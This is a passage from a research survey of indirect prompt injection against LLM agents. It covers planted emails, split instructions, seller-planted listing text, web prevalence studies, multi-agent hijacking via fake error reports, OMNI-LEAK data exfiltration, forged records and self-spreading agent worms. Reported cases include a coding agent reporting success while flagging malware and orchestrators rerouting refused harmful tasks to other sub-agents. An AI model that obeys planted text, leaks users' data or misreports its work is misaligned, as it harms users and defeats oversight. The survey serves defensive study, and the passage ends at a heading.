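Chang and colleagues then tested both hurdles together. They took one user's mailbox from the Enron archive, a public collection of real company email, and had a language model write ten questions the user might often ask. They planted one email for each question and ran every test five times, for 50 runs per result.

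A single agent built with the AutoGen framework could search the mailbox, send email, list contacts and run Python code. The multi-agent tests used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator assigns work to sub-agents that handle files, write code and run it. The researchers added a sub-agent that searched the mailbox.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Supplied" means the researchers put the malicious instruction directly into the context, as most earlier studies did. "Retrieved" means the agent had to find the planted email by searching. These figures are for the version of the email that matched the questions most closely. It appeared in the top five search results in at least 98 per cent of runs.

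| System and attacker's goal | GPT-4o, supplied | GPT-4o, retrieved | GPT-4o-mini, supplied | GPT-4o-mini, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent: give a fixed answer | 4 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Single agent: send an email with a phishing link | 77 | 84 | 87 | 74 |
| Single agent: send a phishing link to every contact | 100 | 98 | 44 | 84 |
| Single agent: run a script that steals login keys | 2 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
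| Magentic-One: run a script that steals login keys | 58 | 80 | 54 | 36 |

Because the email was almost always retrieved, the results depended on whether the model followed it, which varied greatly with the attacker's goal. As a single agent, GPT-4o sent a phishing link to the user's whole address book in nearly every run but almost never ran the script. Chang and colleagues think GPT-4o was wary of text that looked openly harmful and much more willing to carry out routine email work. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* showed a similar pattern.

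GPT-4o was far less cautious about the script in Magentic-One, where the attack's success rate rose from 2 to 80 per cent. Retrieval explains little of the increase, since the rate also rose from 2 to 58 per cent when the researchers supplied the text directly. Chang and colleagues suggest that the sub-agent running the code trusted it because it came from another agent, and never saw the planted email or the user's request. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers also rewrote the malicious instruction for the multi-agent test, and better wording could account for part of the increase. Using the same wording in both systems would have separated the two explanations.

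In Magentic-One, GPT-4o-mini ran the script less often than GPT-4o did, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4o-mini's unreliability in following instructions. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. The broader result, that one planted email can get through a realistic search and trigger a tool call, depends less on the model.

### Instructions split across several sources

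A filter that checks each retrieved document separately relies on a malicious instruction being complete in at least one of them. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Divide and Inject* by splitting instructions into incomplete pieces that an agent had to put together. They ran seven models on email, GitHub and Slack tasks, with attack goals such as leaking data, deleting it or damaging someone's reputation.

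Split instructions succeeded in 61.4 per cent of cases on average, compared with 32.8 per cent for whole instructions that the researchers had refined by the same automated method. The effect of splitting varied widely between models. It raised success from 9.9 to 71.6 per cent on Qwen-3.6-27B and from 37.0 to 91.4 per cent on Gemma-4-31B, but made almost no difference on GPT-4.1 (56.8 per cent whole, 58.0 per cent split). On GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant model, it raised success from 1.2 to 8.6 per cent.

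A further test put the pieces of the instruction in separate tool results. The attack succeeded on average 40.7 per cent of the time in one version and 47.6 per cent in another. Two of the seven models resisted almost completely, while another failed up to 96 per cent of the time.

The researchers obtained these rates by running the target agent up to 129 times for each goal, adjusting the text after every failure, and counting the goal as achieved if any attempt worked. Without that refinement, split instructions succeeded only 5.1 per cent of the time. An attacker who can't practise on a copy of the victim's agent would probably succeed much less than 61 per cent of the time. The tests also gave agents tasks that led them to the planted material, so the results cover only what happens after an agent reaches it.

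### Providers that plant text in their own listings

A seller has a legitimate way to put text in front of an agent, because an agent comparing products has to read about each one. Wang and colleagues found that instructions planted this way swayed simulated users, and they ran experiments that help explain why.

The planted text contained no personal information, but the assistant already had permission to read the user's preferences and history, and it used them to argue for the seller's product. In one of the three test environments, the assistant recommended the product in 43 per cent of cases with neutral text and in nearly every case with the full set of planted instructions.

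This personal argument mattered more than enthusiasm or detail. Wang and colleagues replayed 43 pairs of recommendations to simulated users, who accepted 91 per cent of those that correctly matched the product to their needs and none of those that described the wrong configuration, however long the description. Weaker products gained less from this influence than strong ones, and the study included no product that clearly conflicted with the user's requirements.

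Some of the influence lasted through a conversation. One test used 25 tasks with up to five exchanges each, such as deciding whether to take on an unpaid responsibility. Planted text raised the share of conversations in which the assistant supported the provider's goal from 32 to 92 per cent. The share in which the simulated user gave full approval rose much less, from 8 to 24 per cent.

A rule against promotional text would be a poor remedy for planted instructions because it would also remove ordinary advertising, which is allowed and can be accurate.

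### Planted text on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examines how common planted text is on the web, which laboratory results do not show. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added results from two search services for internet-connected machines. They looked for nearly 4,000 known phrases and checked the matches. About half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 15,387 genuine instances on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl sample alone, roughly eight pages per million contained a genuine instance.

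Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by apparent purpose. An instance could have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt an AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

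Most of the text came from website operators rather than intruders, and much of it was meant to obstruct web crawlers. Only 13 instances were attempts to steal information, so counting every instance as an attack on users would be misleading.

The planted text was also mostly crude. 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of instances, and nearly all told the model to abandon its task. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8 per cent, when smaller models received a page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure. Those trials asked models to summarise pages, so they are weak evidence of how an agent that can spend money or run commands would behave.

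Google also searched Common Crawl in 2026 and had the same problem with false matches, many of them in research papers and security articles. According to SecurityWeek, its researchers found some malicious attempts, along with pranks, efforts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance. A few pages tried to make an AI system send out data, but the researchers saw no significant number of advanced attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes their conclusion that attackers had not yet used published research at scale.

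Both searches relied on known wording, so they would have missed anything new or carefully disguised. Google also excluded social media, leaving it for a separate study.

### Pages that ask agents for money

Finding planted text shows only that somebody wrote it, not that an agent read it, a model followed it or anyone lost money. Reports from the summer of 2026 often did not clearly distinguish between these.

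*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, documents two live campaigns. In the first, a website posed as documentation for a Python package and manipulated search results to attract visitors. Hidden text directed agents to pay for a $3 licence, which it presented as a routine step in fixing a programming error. The page showed human visitors the same payment options. The same person or group had ten code repositories linking to similar sites. In the second campaign, a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden text that described the site as genuine.

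Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and making payments and tested it with 26 models, four of which made the payment. The agent had no spending limit. It ran in a sandbox with no real money, so the results show whether models would pay but are not evidence of real payments. On the DeBank page, two of the 26 models judged the fake site legitimate in some conditions, but none did when they could compare it with the real one.

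The best evidence of possible victims was that the cryptocurrency wallet named on the first page had received payments. However, these were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suggested that they might have come from earlier scams. A company director told SC Media that the low price may have been deliberate, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within typical agents' spending limits. That strategy would make sense for a criminal, but it is not evidence that any agent paid.

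Mascellino's later article, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), makes clear that the model results came from Zscaler's own sandbox. But another later account, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), lists financial losses as a result of the campaigns, although Zscaler's report identifies none. The OECD account is an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor. Anyone who counts incidents from that database would record a confirmed loss where Zscaler had found a live scam and a successful laboratory test.

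Other reports that summer also showed growing interest in such attacks but did not establish how many people they had harmed. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, but these were demonstrations. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target agents. This is evidence that criminals intend to attack agents, and it makes Google's finding from earlier in the year less reassuring.

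TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, also from August, comes closer to showing harm, since its headline places the installations inside corporate networks. Researchers found 120 web domains whose guidance files for AI systems contained unclaimed references, which criminals could exploit to make agents install malware. However, the case does not confirm harm from prompt injection, because the danger came from outdated or invented references rather than instructions that an attacker had planted.

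The shortage of confirmed victims is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a search of the public web cannot find a malicious email planted in a company's mailbox or a message planted in its Slack workspace, where agents are most likely to have access to private data. Victims may also not notice an attack. In the Slack AI demonstration, the user would have seen an ordinary login error and a citation to their own note.

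## How one agent passes planted instructions to another

Chang and colleagues suspected that a sub-agent in their mailbox tests ran a malicious script because it came from another agent, but their experiment could not confirm this. Other groups have studied trust between agents more directly.

### What an orchestrator learns from a report

An orchestrator uses a sub-agent much as it uses any other tool. The orchestrator's assignment becomes the sub-agent's request $U$, the files and pages the sub-agent opens go into its own $X$, and its report returns to the orchestrator as a tool result. The orchestrator uses that report to decide which agent acts next and what to tell it.

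Suppose the meeting assistant from the earlier example had one sub-agent for files and another for catering. The file agent reads the minutes and reports what they contain, including a reminder that Thursday's lunch for twelve is still outstanding. The orchestrator turns this into a task without seeing the minutes, and the catering agent, which hasn't seen them either, receives an order for twelve lunches as its user's request. The reminder had no authority in the file agent's $X$, but it carries a user's authority once it reaches the catering agent's $U$.

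*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) divides the information that agents exchange into data and metadata. Data is the content, such as the summary of the minutes. Metadata describes how the work is going, and includes error messages, progress updates and notices that a task is finished. A sub-agent's report often mixes the two in one passage, and the sub-agent may have copied either from the document it was reading.

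An orchestrator has practical reasons to believe both the data and the status information that another agent reports. It delegated the reading to avoid doing it itself, and checking the data would mean opening the source again. It depends even more on the status information because it has no other way to learn that a step failed, and if it ignored errors, it would get stuck on problems such as a locked file.

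An experiment without an attacker suggests how closely agents follow such messages. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, made tool calls fail and varied the error text that five OpenAI models received. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. When the agent could see the mistake in its own call, such as an amount in the wrong format, the wording made almost no difference. When a service had rejected a call because of a rate limit, agents completed 6 per cent of tasks if the message only told them to wait before retrying, and 88 per cent if it named the call to repeat. After a login expired, advice to run a terminal command cut GPT-6 Astra's success from 75 to 6 per cent. The agents had no terminal, but they had a login tool that would have fixed the problem.

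Xu and Wu tested single agents with honest messages. But an orchestrator told about a file it has not opened is in much the same position as an agent told about a rate limit, because each has only the message to rely on.

### False error reports

Triedman and colleagues showed in March 2025 that an outsider could exploit this reliance. They tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. AutoGen offered three ways to coordinate the agents, so they tested five systems in all.

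In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page, and the page led it to download a file. In the AutoGen and MetaGPT versions, the file contained a fake error message stating that its contents could be seen only by running it. The sub-agent that reads files reported this as an obstacle. The orchestrator looked for an agent that could get past it and gave the file to the one that runs code. The file held a program that would have given an outsider remote control of the computer, but the researchers had altered the code-running agent to log the attempt and stop.

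They varied the format of the error and the wording of the user's request, and ran each variant ten times. Averaged across models, the attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time on MetaGPT, 53 per cent on Crew AI, and between 58 and 64 per cent on the three AutoGen systems. These summary figures are approximate, because the rates published for individual models on AutoGen average higher. When a single page contained both the false error and the program, success on AutoGen fell to around 20 per cent.

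The same systems resisted cruder attempts. Three injection texts from earlier research worked at most 1 per cent of the time. When the user directly asked for the malicious program, GPT-4o never ran it and refused outright in 72 per cent of trials. With the false error, GPT-4o ran the program in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the system.

Triedman and colleagues call this "control-flow hijacking" and distinguish it from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents rather than any one agent's reasoning. The distinction is less clear than they suggest, since a false error that arrives in a file and causes a tool call fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection. The near-zero baseline shows only that three known texts failed, and Ye and colleagues later found reason to think that models resist mainly by recognising familiar attacks. A fairer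 baseline would have given the same false error to a single agent with all the tools.

The attack can succeed without a misled orchestrator. In one of the AutoGen systems, the agents take turns in a fixed order, so no orchestrator chooses who acts next, yet the attack still succeeded 58 per cent of the time. The agents could see part of each other's history, and that was apparently enough.

### How a system fails when its agents resist

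An agent's caution protects the system only if the agent sees enough to recognise the danger and the other agents respect its refusal. Triedman and colleagues logged failures of both kinds. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told it to run the program. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

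*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) traced similar failures to the way frameworks divide work. Magentic-One gives its sub-agents one small action at a time. In one example, its orchestrator identified a request as harmful, but the sub-agent received only its own step and carried it out. LangGraph, another framework, passed along the full request. Its orchestrator did not detect the harm, and when the first sub-agent refused, the orchestrator gave the job to a second sub-agent, which finished it.

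These examples show why a sub-agent's refusal may not stop a harmful task, although they began with harmful requests from users and so do not show how planted text gets in. An orchestrator is meant to work around failed steps, and it can treat a refusal as one more failure. Smaller assignments also make each sub-agent less likely to see what the whole task is for.

A sub-agent may also obey a command from another agent that it would have resisted in a document. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware by three routes. Seventeen did so when the attacker typed the command, 15 when it came from a retrieved document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. They conclude that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy. A simpler explanation is that the second agent received the command as an assignment rather than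 as text it had read.

The 100 per cent figure makes the comparison look stronger than it is, because only one model had resisted the typed command and only three had resisted the document. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, found the opposite order in a six-agent system, where attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time and attacks through tool results 43 per cent. Their figures are also inconclusive, because they used 2024 models and reported the highest of three results for each attack.

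### OMNI-LEAK

The systems that Triedman and colleagues attacked could run any code, but a company would normally restrict what its agents can access. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary access control would stop a planted instruction from spreading between agents.

The researchers built an orchestrator with two sub-agents. A database agent turned questions into database queries, and a notification agent wrote and sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private table that included their Social Security numbers. Only privileged users could reach the private table. For anyone else, the database agent could not read that table or learn that it existed.

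The attacker lacked this privilege but could put text in the department name field of the public table. Naik and colleagues do not specify how the text would get there, but suggest it could come from a junior employee with permission to add records or a customer whose complaint goes into a database automatically. The attacker then had to wait for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the planted text while answering, fetched the Social Security numbers, and told the orchestrator that someone needed to email them to a certain address. The orchestrator assigned this to the notification agent, which sent the email.

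#### The measure E

Naik and colleagues wrote ten planted texts, each in two versions. One version named the private table and column, and the other assumed the attacker knew nothing about how the database was organised. They combined these with five harmless questions, three sizes of database and ten repeats, which made 3,000 runs for each of five models. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

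They reported the results as $E$, the expected number of user queries for each successful attack:

$$E = \left\lceil \frac{\text{total runs}}{\text{successful runs}} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. An $E$ of 6 means about one leak for every six queries, so a lower $E$ is worse for the owner. The three numbers in each cell of the table below are for databases of 5, 20 and 100 employees.

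| Model used for all agents | $E$, attacker knows the structure | $E$, attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞, ∞ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ∞, ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞, ∞ |

Hiding the database's structure helped somewhat with GPT-4.1 and very little with the two weakest models. Database size had no consistent effect on how often attacks succeeded, but each successful attack exposed every employee's number, so larger databases leaked more.

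Each number comes from 500 runs, so the infinity sign means that no attack succeeded in those runs, not that none could. The figures average over good and bad attack texts, so an attacker who knew which worked best would need fewer queries. But all five questions were about departments, the field that held the planted text. A real privileged user would also ask about other things, and those queries might not involve that field.

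On the three models that leaked regularly, users got a correct answer at least 92 per cent of the time without an attack, but only 62 to 87 per cent of the time with one. So an attentive user might have noticed that something was wrong, though perhaps only after the email had been sent.

#### Why access control was not enough

The access rules worked as intended. An attacker who used the system directly could not have extracted the numbers with any wording, because the database agent had no access to them in that session. But the rules checked who was asking, and this user was entitled to see the private table. The planted instructions therefore ran with that user's permissions, as in the confused deputy problem. Slack AI failed in a similar way. The user's permissions were correct, but a public message controlled what happened to private text.

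The rules also didn't restrict where the notification agent could send the numbers, only who could read them. Neither sub-agent could have emailed the numbers to the attacker on its own, since the database agent had no email tool and the notification agent had no access to the database. The orchestrator combined the two agents' abilities, as it was designed to do.

#### A strong orchestrator with a weaker sub-agent

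Naik and colleagues then mixed their most and least resistant models. Attacks rarely succeeded when GPT-4.1-mini was the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 was both sub-agents. $E$ was 84, infinite and 250 for attackers who knew the structure, and infinite for those who did not.

With the models swapped, the strong orchestrator gave much less protection. $E$ was 14, 15 and 16 for attackers who knew the structure, compared with 6, 4 and 6 when GPT-4.1-mini filled every role. For attackers who did not know the structure, $E$ was 6, 6 and 9, which is no better than with GPT-4.1-mini in every role.

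According to the researchers, GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the planted instruction in its report. Claude Sonnet 4 often recognised such text as suspicious when it read the original, but as the orchestrator it received GPT-4.1-mini's reasonable-sounding account of what the task required. The paraphrase had removed the signs of an attack, so a filter on the orchestrator's input would also have difficulty detecting it.

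#### The variant in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed

Claude Sonnet 4's clean record did not hold when the attacker's goal changed. In a variant without the notification agent, the planted instructions were to put the private numbers in the public table, where the attacker could read them. The model failed about once in every ten queries when the attacker knew the structure ($E$ of 12, 9 and 10), and much less often when the attacker did not (78, 450 and 500).

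The planted texts were otherwise almost identical. The model dismissed the planted entry as malicious in the main version but sometimes took it for a genuine requirement of the database in the variant, so its perfect score against one goal was a poor predictor of its score against the other. Naik and colleagues think safety training may have taught the model to be wary of suspicious email addresses, but they did not test this.

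The researchers ran the same attacks on a database agent without an orchestrator, so the variant also allows a direct comparison between one agent and two. When the attacker did not know the structure, adding an orchestrator made GPT-4.1 easier to attack, with $E$ falling from 167–250 to 42–63, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly harder to attack. Adding agents can therefore raise or lower the risk, so testing a single agent cannot replace testing the whole system.

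### Agents that recruit each other in ServiceNow

A commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist, had a similar weakness. It adds AI agents to ServiceNow's software, which companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. The security company AppOmni found that one agent could recruit another to finish a task, even though nobody had placed them in the same workflow. By default, agents published to the same channel joined one team and could discover each other.

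In AppOmni's demonstration, an attacker with few privileges, who could not read other people's tickets, created a ticket with instructions in its description. An administrator later asked an agent to categorise the ticket, a job that requires little more than reading. The agent followed the planted instructions and recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. Both agents worked with the administrator's permissions, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

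This resembles the *OMNI-LEAK* variant that worked against Claude Sonnet 4, since the private text never left the system and no suspicious email address appeared. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to send records out by email and give an attacker's account administrator rights.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni's researcher agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) in November that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". The attack worked only where the agents' tools could run without a person approving each action. Administrators could also guard against it by putting the agents in different teams. But few administrators would guess that publishing two agents to one channel gives the harmless one access to the powerful one. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, and its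 account describes a demonstration, not an attack on a customer.

### Newer models

The models in *OMNI-LEAK* date from 2025. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested newer models in two widely used programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can both hand work to cheaper sub-agents. Opus 5 delegated to Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-Sol delegated to GPT-5.6-Terra in Codex.

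Commands addressed openly to AI readers failed everywhere the researchers tried them, but forged records often worked. The agents had to answer 180 questions about invented facts by searching a folder of files. Each folder held the true record and at least one forgery. A careful reader could spot a forgery because it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The table shows how many of the 180 answers followed the forgery.

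| System and type of forgery | Strong model reads | Weak model reads | Strong model delegates to weak | Strong model delegates to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | not tested | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | not tested | 180 | not tested |

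In the first three rows, delegating to an equal model caused almost no errors, so using a weaker model as the reader matters more than delegating itself. The last two rows show that strong models are not always safe when they read for themselves, since GPT-5.6-Sol accepted nearly every forged correction notice without a sub-agent.

The title also overstates the result a little. With five forged documents, Claude Code gave 75 wrong answers, compared with 136 for Haiku alone, so the orchestrator caught some of its sub-agent's mistakes.

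In that test, Wang and Mannby could read the reports that Haiku sent to Opus 5. When Opus 5 opened the forgery itself, it pointed out the missing reference in all 180 runs, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. Opus 5 accepted the false claim in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left out the warning, and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it. This supports the account of paraphrase in *OMNI-LEAK*, but missing warnings cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 did much worse with a report that included the warning than with the file. With the archivist's note, the reports left out the warning even more often, but this made no clear difference to the answer.

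Wang and Mannby suggest that delegating also removes the occasion to check. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 tool-using turns when it searched the five-document folders itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They call their explanation a hypothesis because they did not test it by forcing or forbidding a check.

In a separate comparison, models accepted the same false report more often when it arrived as a sub-agent's result (85 per cent of runs) than as a message from a fellow agent (46 per cent). An orchestrator may give more weight to an answer it has asked for.

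Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to everyday use. First, the researchers made the orchestrators delegate. In Claude Code, they did this by removing Opus 5's file tools, whereas in normal use it could open the file itself. Second, the harm was a wrong answer rather than a tool call, although a forged record that changed a payment address or a software setting could still lead to a harmful call, with no planted command to detect.

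An orchestrator that consults several sub-agents might receive a report that contradicts the bad one. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested this with eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in three agent programs. Each orchestrator had four sub-agents, and the researchers gave one of them a harmful goal. The study therefore covers what happens after a sub-agent has gone wrong, but not how planted text causes this.

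Even when another sub-agent contradicted the harmful advice, the orchestrator followed it or let its source act in 72.0 per cent of cases on average. The rate was around 50 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol and 100 per cent for Kimi-K2.6. These rates cover only runs in which a contradiction reached the orchestrator, and often none did. Kimi-K2.6 nevertheless had one of the lowest scores for actual harm, so following bad advice did not always cause damage.

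The labels shown to the orchestrator seemed to affect which sub-agents it consulted. It obtained the harmful sub-agent's response in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the labels correctly stated which sub-agents came from its own model family, and in 74.6 per cent when the labels were reversed. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to the labels, but in the examples they print, the set of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not account for all of it.

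The harmful advice still spread in 13.4 per cent of tasks when all four sub-agents had reported and the orchestrator corrected its course before anyone acted, compared with 56.5 per cent when the correction came after the first action. Once a sub-agent had completed a dangerous action, the system undid the harm in only 3.9 per cent of cases.

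## Instructions that persist and spread

In the systems described so far, planted text passed between agents within a single task. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and an instruction saved in those notes can take effect long after the original message is gone. If the instruction makes the agent repeat it to other agents, it can spread like a computer worm, with no further effort from the attacker.

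### From a message to a lasting instruction

An agent's context, including any outside content $X$, disappears when a session ends. An agent with long-term memory relies on files that software loads into the context when the next session starts. OpenClaw, for example, loads files describing the agent's personality and working rules into the system prompt, which is part of the developer's rules $D$. Suppose the meeting assistant had copied the lunch reminder into such a file as a standing order for Thursdays. The reminder had no authority when it arrived in $X$, but a week later it would return in $D$ and outrank the employee's requests.

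Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the danger as a sequence of three events:

$$\text{write}(f, t_w) \prec \text{reload}(f, t_r) \prec \text{act}(t_a)$$

An agent writes text influenced by an attacker into a file. Software later loads the file back into the agent's context, and the agent then does something risky, such as sending a message or running a command. Weeks may separate the first step from the last, so a filter that examines one session at a time would not capture the whole sequence.

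In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in agents' configuration files and restarted the agents five times. The agents did not remove the instruction by themselves, and it was still in the file at the end of all 90 trials. Saving text can also make it more persuasive. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which agents sometimes recorded a user's claim in their notes more confidently than the user had made it.

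### Text that copies itself

Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Prompt Infection*, planting instructions that made each agent pass them on to the next. These self-copying instructions worked better than ordinary ones in most of the scenarios tested. Simulated societies of agents were also vulnerable, especially when their memory retrieval was unprotected. The experiments mainly used simple multi-agent systems. The proposed defence, marking messages that came from other agents, significantly reduced infections when combined with other measures.

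Whether copies multiply depends on how many agents each infected agent reaches. If it meets $k$ clean agents and infects each with probability $p$, the expected number of new infections is

$$R_0 = kp.$$

An outbreak tends to grow when $R_0$ is above 1. If $p$ is 0.4, for instance, each infected agent has to meet at least three others for $R_0$ to exceed 1. Researchers can estimate $p$ in laboratory tests, but $k$ depends on how people connect their agents.

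Assuming that $k$ was 5, Zhang and colleagues projected that about 95 per cent of 40,000 OpenClaw installations would become infected, even with the most resistant model they tested. This is not a forecast, because they also assumed that every agent had the same number of contacts and that each contact was as risky as a laboratory trial, in which the infected agent had up to three attempts of eight turns each.

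### How far the copies travelled

Four 2026 studies measured this kind of spread. Zhang and colleagues used OpenClaw agents, and Zha and Wang used three frameworks, which they did not name while the developers worked on fixes. *Mind Viruses*, by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, studied ideas and instructions that agents persuade each other to adopt. *Share-Borne AI Virus* covers personal assistants that never talk to each other but read documents their users share. In the table, a hop is one transfer to a new agent.

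| Study | Setting | Models | Measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw agents in a simulated chat channel | MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Nemotron-3-Super, Kimi-K2.5 | 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded (40–84% by model); chains of up to 5 hops |
| Zha and Wang | Three frameworks connected to chat apps | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 hops within each framework and across frameworks |
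| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Teams of six coding agents; chains of agents meeting in pairs | Mainly Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Some ideas survived many hops in chains of up to 10 |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 36 simulated workplaces and households using OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38–98% of assistants by model; up to 8 hops in larger simulations |

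The percentages are not comparable because the studies defined success differently. In the OpenClaw chat tests, an attack succeeded only if the agent saved the instruction, carried out a harmful action after a restart and included the instruction in a later reply. In the document-sharing tests, an attack succeeded if the attacker's goal remained in the assistant's memory. Zha and Wang reported 100 per cent compliance for both of their models but did not say how many trials that figure covered.

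Rewording was one limit on how far instructions spread. Zhang and colleagues' chains averaged 3.0 hops out of a possible 5 when agents had to write out the instruction themselves, and 4.8 when it was in a skill package, an add-on that each agent installed unchanged. But rewording does not always stop the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw a message about American dominance turn into one about the agents' dependence on their computing infrastructure. In some of their chains, the original idea faded while the altered message spread as well as before.

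The main document-sharing attack avoided this problem by having assistants send their documents to an outside service, where the attacker restored the full instruction. Its results therefore apply only to assistants that can contact unknown servers. When assistants had to reproduce the instruction from memory alone, it degraded with every hop.

The spread was also limited by how often clean assistants read infected documents. Assistants that read one adopted the attacker's goal 69 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55 per cent of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. In the larger simulations, which had 30 assistants each, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions. One widely read document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote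 it, and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could read the document again.

### Which agents were susceptible

Papadopoulos and colleagues found large differences between models. In the coding teams, a message calling for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more easily. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on instructions even when they were already in its own personality file, and warned the other agent instead. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible there as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model was not always safer.

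The researchers had refined their messages on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which may make other models look more resistant than they are. The document-sharing study shows how much refining an attack for a particular model can matter. Its attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs to meet the study's standard for success. The researchers stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, about a fifth of attacks had reached a second assistant.

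Idle agents without a defined role were also more susceptible than agents with work to do. Tasks protected agents mostly by distracting them, since an infected agent that found project files often failed to pass the message on. A colourful personality did not protect agents, and one playing a pirate accepted the instructions in character.

When the researchers told agents they were on a social network, the agents were more suspicious and infection rates fell substantially. The researchers then built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where messages had to spread through public posts. Their usual method failed, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. On Gemini 3 Flash, the message spread moderately, but only after they added conventional malware.

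A short paragraph that warned agents about self-spreading ideas completely prevented infection in the cases tested. It still worked when the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the instructions.

Zhang and colleagues had much less success with written warnings. Their strongest warning told agents never to change their own configuration files because of a message, web page or add-on. It reduced the attack success rate from 65 to 37 per cent across four models. Agents often read the warning and the planted instruction in the same file, gave them equal weight and followed whichever was more specific. The two studies also used different models, attacks and warnings, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. A warning is easy to add, but an owner cannot assume it will work on an untested combination of model and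 attack.

### Containing the spread

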